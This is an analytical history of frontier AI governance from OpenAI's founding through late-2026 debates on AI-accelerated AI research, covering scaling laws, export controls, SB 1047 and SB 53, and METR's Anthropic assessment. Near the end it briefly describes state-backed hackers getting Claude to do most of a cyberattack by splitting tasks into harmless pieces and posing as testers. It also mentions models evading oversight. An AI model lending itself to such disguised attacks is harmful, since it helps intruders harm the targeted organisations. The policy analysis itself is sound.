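The founders were right about resources. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. Google really was ahead, unlike Germany in 1942. The founders were less accurate about timing. Musk thought in early 2016 that DeepMind's chance of building a true general intelligence would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Groves had followed much the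 same rule, which makes almost any evidence look like a reason to hurry.

The need to keep up with Google also changed OpenAI. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete but still publishing its results might be making things worse, because Google could copy its work. Musk left the board that February, and in December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% unless it raised billions of dollars a year. OpenAI had been founded to be free of investors, but within four years, in 2019, it created a profit-making arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

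Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jury ruled only on the timing, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury therefore did not decide whether the founders broke a promise.

### How scaling laws allowed forecasts

Sutskever changed his mind about computing power soon after OpenAI began. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI mainly lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He had found an important cause of progress but had no way to calculate its effect. In July 2017 he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win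 programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. The chatbots came roughly on time. The theorems and the programming victories took until 2025 and 2026, and robotics is still not solved.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied part of the calculation. At OpenAI they trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss. To calculate the loss, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over many tokens. Lower is better. With enough data and the best choice of model size, the loss *L* fell with compute *C* as a power law:

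L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers its loss to 2.67 and raises that probability to about 7%.

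These gains are small but very regular. Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The trend is a power law, which forms a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a laboratory could train a series of cheap models, plot their losses, and extend the line to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. The loss of OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was close to the line. But nobody could have predicted from the line which abilities a model would have, such as GPT-3's ability to do simple arithmetic or translate after seeing a few examples.

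Later researchers revised the law in two ways. The first revision changed how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for bigger models, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla, trained with about the same compute but nearly five times as much text, beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

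The second revision concerned the shape of the curve. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the form now usually used, L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the floor, and treats it as a local description of the data because the slope can differ from one range to another. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that omitting the floor can easily make the exponent look less than half its true size. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent fitted to one set of training runs is 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. Two exponents fit those runs better, about 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones. At 0.032, ten times the compute removes only about 7% of the loss above the floor. Progress at large scale may therefore take more compute than the 2020 formula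 implied, though it is still predictable.

None of this was secret. In May 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, and any ministry could have read the 2020 paper. Insiders had an advantage mainly because they believed the trend would continue and staked money on it. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, were among the seven people who left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021.

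### What governments saw

Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Obama's officials had heard of the concern by October 2016, when a White House report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy".

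DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a much greater impression in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese game with far too many positions for a computer to search, and many experts had expected machines to need another decade to master it. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and that July China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese government had already listed AI among its priorities for the internet industry in July 2015, so the matches probably sped up an existing policy rather than starting a new one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee probably gave AlphaGo too much credit when he called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

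Musk forwarded a news report about the Chinese plan to his colleagues at OpenAI, predicting that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and suggesting that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, agreed, and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and later a "government project". They had already been discussing a for-profit structure for at least a week, so the Chinese plan only strengthened the case for one.

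Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. This gave people who understood the industry direct access to government, but the commission's mandate was national security, and its final report of March 2021 was mostly about competing with China. The report warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It recommended raising federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

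The European Commission was more worried about harm to citizens. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. This worked well for a program sold to rank CVs. But GPT-3, released eleven months earlier, had no single purpose, and the draft made no specific provision for models like it. If a firm built a recruitment tool on such a model, the duties would fall mainly on that firm, which had not trained the model and could not easily inspect it. Member states began discussing amendments on general-purpose systems in November 2021, and the final Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models.

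### GPT-2 and the limits of holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, but they had no evidence of how likely this was. At first they released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. They released larger ones in May, August and November, while outside researchers studied possible misuse.

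Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or of breaking with scientific openness. Others copied the model, which made the delay less useful. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

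GPT-2 looks harmless from 2026, and OpenAI clearly overestimated its danger. The fears were still reasonable, because people did use later models for scams and propaganda. The nine-month delay did very little harm, and it let OpenAI practise a staged release before the stakes were high. But staged release worked only while models were hard to copy, and a single group that declined to wait was enough to end it, as with neutron counts in 1939. OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters and sold access to the model instead. Keeping a model private now brought in money as well as reducing misuse, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of the secrecy was restraint.

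### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment and expertise for making advanced chips. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Officials knew that leading models needed thousands of such chips, that Chinese firms could not yet make them in quantity, and that a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies supplied the essential machines. They said they wanted to hold back China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance. The rule did not limit what American laboratories could train.

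The first version had an obvious loophole. It covered only chips that passed thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands work together. Nvidia, the main supplier, soon offered Chinese customers a chip that calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The department closed the loophole a year later, after Chinese firms had had time to stock up.

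The export controls on advanced chips have had mixed results. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that its problem had never been money but the ban on these chips, which is good evidence that the controls hurt. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. They have at least been easy to adjust, as Collingridge advised for decisions made under uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

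### Whether an earlier rule could have fitted

Arguably, no rule written before 2020 could have fitted the technology. In 2017 even OpenAI's leaders expected to reach AGI through agents that competed in simulated worlds, and they were putting much of their effort into a video game and a robot hand. A regulator who consulted the best-informed people in the field would have prepared for the wrong kind of AI. The European draft of 2021 left out something important even though GPT-3 was already public. A detailed early law might also have been expensive to comply with, which would have favoured Google.

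This argument is convincing about detailed rules, but a rule does not have to describe the technology. By OpenAI's estimate, training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took about half as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-3. A 2018 law requiring companies to report any training run at least as large as the largest so far would have covered GPT-3 without mentioning language. Governments would have learned from the reports what was coming, though not what to do about it. However, no government is known to have considered such a law, so this counterfactual fails the minimal-rewrite rule.

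Control within the laboratories passes that test more easily, because the people in charge had proposed it. Google had promised DeepMind a neutral board, and Altman had proposed a second key. In 2014 and 2015 the choices had lasting consequences, only a few laboratories were committed, and the people who worried about AGI made the decisions. They could have given independent outsiders the power to block a release, perhaps at both laboratories. Instead they used the window to start a competitor, and missed the chance to bind either laboratory while that was still easy.

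Such a board might not have kept control for long. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), two former board members testified to concerns about his truthfulness. When he was dismissed, Microsoft had already committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

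## The first attempts to govern frontier AI, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the American chip controls. Anyone, including officials and journalists, could now try a leading language model on a free web page, without reading a paper or writing code. The technology was not very new. The model was descended from GPT-3, and the scaling laws had given insiders good reason to expect something like it. According to a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users by the end of January.

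It also made the companies hurry. In January 2023 Microsoft promised to invest more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, and Google rushed to launch a competing chatbot. Governments were beginning to pay attention just as the companies had more reason to go faster.

### Two public warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit.

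The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Signers included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Akhil (2023) told subscribers to the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that the Franck Report and Szilard's petition of 1945 were relevant again.

No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so a pause might have changed little for OpenAI, but he did not commit to one. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter. One refusal could defeat the proposal, as it could Szilard's 1939 scheme, and the letter did not explain how anyone would check that a company had stopped.

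On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, and the organisers' post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had. Like the 2015 letter, the statement committed nobody to anything, but it made the concern much harder for politicians to dismiss. Eight days later the British government announced a summit on AI safety.

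### Promises and a reporting rule

On 16 May Altman had told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. President Biden's officials started with measures the companies would accept. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which set no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the parameters set in training) from theft; and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits.

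Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order (Federal Register 2023). It rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government whether they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed when testers tried to make it do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

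The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A cluster just large enough to be reportable would need at least 12 days to perform that many operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model of the day, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Officials were trying to learn about the next generation of models before it existed, but they gained no power to stop a company from training or releasing any model.

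Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and left each country to make its own rules.

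The more useful result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first, to test models and do research, and had commissioned a report on the science of AI risk, led by Bengio. The United States set up its own institute. The institutes gave governments staff who could judge models for themselves, but they needed developers' consent to examine a model before its release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the risk levels at which they would not develop or release a model.

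### Europe's amended draft

The European Union was the only one of these governments to pass a law with large penalties. Its 2021 draft AI Act was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models instead of starting again. An existing draft had helped Kennedy and Khrushchev in the same way in 1963.

The additions nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral in Paris. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Under the final Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic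 risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission designed the high-risk rules first, but the rules on general-purpose models, a late addition, are already in force.

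### Five days at OpenAI

The American and British measures relied heavily on laboratories to restrain themselves. OpenAI seemed well equipped to do so, because the board of its non-profit parent governed all its activities and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November 2023 that the board had removed Altman. O'Brien (2023) reported that the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

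Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director, testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone else accept the decision, and it gave the staff almost no evidence to support it. Mira Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, worked to bring Altman back. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed proof of wrongdoing. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening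 to leave, as did Sutskever. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and its collapse would have ended the sale.

Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, then resigned, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The board had real formal power, but using it could destroy the company, because the people and the computers could go elsewhere. A board that explained itself better might have kept more of the staff, but any future board that wanted to halt a profitable model would face the same difficulty.

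### California's SB 1047

Congress passed no law on frontier models, so the strongest American attempt to regulate the laboratories came from California, where most of them have their headquarters. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost threshold would have kept universities and small firms exempt as computing became cheaper.

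Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm was illegal. The developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

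Wiener argued that governments had a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands". Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted California's AI bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would stifle innovation. Developers who publish their models' weights objected that they can't shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee every alteration. The final text partly met this objection. It applied the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled, and it made anyone who spent more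 than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations altering a model responsible for the result. Developers still had to take reasonable care over cheaper alterations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that size was a poor measure of danger. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

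Newsom's point about size soon looked stronger. The DeepSeek model that nearly matched OpenAI's best in January 2025 was built on one that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. The bill let a state agency revise that threshold from 2027 but not remove the $100 million condition, so the law would not have covered a model that was cheap to train, however capable it was. His point about settings was weaker, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting.

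### What SB 53 kept

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had asked a group of experts to help the state write better rules. Wiener drew on their work for a second bill, SB 53 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million.

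| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Main duties fall on | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses its limits, publishes them and must follow them |
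| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown ability | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

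SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and its largest fine is at most 0.2% of a liable company's annual revenue. But it turned some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a large developer that ignores its own published plan now breaks the law. The developer can weaken the plan but must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers must publish their reports on each model, whereas the European rules require disclosure to regulators.

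The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Both bills included protections for employees who report dangers.

### Washington changes direction

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model known to have passed the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the repeal.

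CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the summit in Paris that February, which France named the AI Action Summit, shifted the focus from safety towards adopting AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that more than 60 governments, including China's, signed the final declaration.

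The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, for different reasons. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* called the meeting a missed opportunity. But the declaration dealt mostly with matters such as sustainability and the future of work, and would not have bound any laboratory even if both countries had signed. The refusals mattered more as a sign that the agreement reached at Bletchley had not lasted.

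Trump's allies then tried to stop the states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order could not repeal state laws by itself, but it set up a team of government lawyers to challenge them in court.

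### Was a chance lost?

People who think a rare chance was lost can point to the favourable conditions of 2023, when the public was alarmed, only a few companies could train a leading model, and their chiefs were asking for regulation. These conditions did not last. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That August, investors and industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The entrenchment Collingridge described had happened within about two years.

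Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued against that reading since 2023, when they criticised the pause letter for concentrating on speculative dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt inventions slowly. They think governments should prepare for many possible harms and gather evidence, and that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies. They have also argued that safety is not a property of a model, because a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to separate marketing from fraud. They therefore think the best place to stop fraud is often elsewhere, such as in email filters.

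Later events partly support both sides. No publicly known incident has caused harm on the scale that SB 1047 defined, and developers have trained models far more powerful than GPT-4 without the catastrophe that some signers of the pause letter feared. The compute thresholds also became outdated quickly, as DeepSeek showed, so a strict law written in 2023 would soon have needed to be amended.

The evidence of danger has grown, however. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In November it reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The hackers had split the job into harmless-looking pieces and pretended to be testing defences. This tactic supports Narayanan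 and Kapoor's point about context, but the attack is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful models raise no special concern.

The two readings conflict more over bans than over reporting. Disclosure, incident reports and outside testing produce the evidence that Newsom, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to go without these measures. Repealing the federal reporting rule was therefore a loss, even if the danger was uncertain. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases is harder to judge, because nobody knew how a court would measure such a risk.

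The veto is one of the best counterfactuals in either technology's history, because the text was complete, both houses had passed it, and one informed person could have signed it. Three of the hinge conditions clearly held, and by this report's test the legislature used its window, although the bill failed. Lasting stakes are the doubtful condition, because California could legislate again and did so within a year, whereas the hydrogen bomb test of 1952 could not be undone. However, the vetoed bill was stronger than the later law and would have been hard to revive.

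### What remained in late 2026

California's SB 53 and the European rules for general-purpose models are both in force, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The British and American institutes still test models, but in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Companies also still have the safety plans they adopted voluntarily, and California now requires large developers to follow theirs.

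In June 2026 Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

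The same note mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The government had therefore found a danger serious enough to justify compelling a company to act, after rejecting general rules that would have made clear in advance when companies should expect this. As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of the several bills before it that would set such rules.

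## The 2026 proposals to slow AI that speeds up its own development

The bills before Congress respond to AI models doing a growing share of the research inside AI companies that produces better models. Many researchers, company heads and legislators fear that progress will soon be too fast to govern. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet a neighbour. The European Union took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into law. If AI improves twice as fast as it used to, a legislature that takes equally long will have to deal with more than six years' worth of progress at the old pace.

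### How faster research could feed on itself

Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. In the weaker form that exists now, researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so they finish the next model sooner.

Whether AI keeps accelerating its own development depends on two numbers. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, each new generation makes research *s* times as fast, and each further improvement takes *d* times as much research as the last, because people find the easy ideas first. After *n* steps, a generation takes 12 × (*d*/*s*)ⁿ months. If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1, successive generations take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. If *d* is 1.5, the limit is 48 months. If *d* equals *s*, every generation still takes a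 year, and if *d* is larger, each generation takes longer than the last, even with AI's help.

Real research would hit some limit first. If half the time in a project is spent waiting for training runs, even researchers who thought instantly could only double its pace. Still, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, reports that in some economic models many years of progress could shrink into months. METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI had already outdone human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The median expert gave a probability of 20.5%, and the median superforecaster 18%.

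However, in an early METR trial described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. They did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection, and believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about current models, but it gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. By February 2026, METR thought that AI was probably helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but could not measure by how much (METR 2026). Many programmers refused to join a new study because they did not want to work without AI.

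Anthropic then reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He reasoned that if a researcher spends half their time on other work, and code is useless without that work, then even instant coding would only double the researcher's output, including code. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that coding had taken up at least seven eighths of the job or that extra code is useful by itself.

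Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One of Kwa's readers described a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code adds little, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence came from inside Anthropic, where METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free.

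METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the speed-up may not extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade to messier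 work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Given the 2025 trial, that number deserves little weight. If it were true, something other than staff effort would have to be limiting progress, since the models were improving only twice as fast.

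Outsiders could hardly have found this out, because the estimate relied on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed since the spring. The public models are also becoming harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

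The public cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether *s* is likely to stay above *d*. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them.

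Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check and said the information was also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

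### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public version with the private one, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold.

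METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the report covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. A threshold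 based on expectation gives earlier warning, which matters if Collingridge was right that proof usually comes when control is already difficult, but it is even harder for outsiders to test than one based on measurement.

### From a letter to a waiting period

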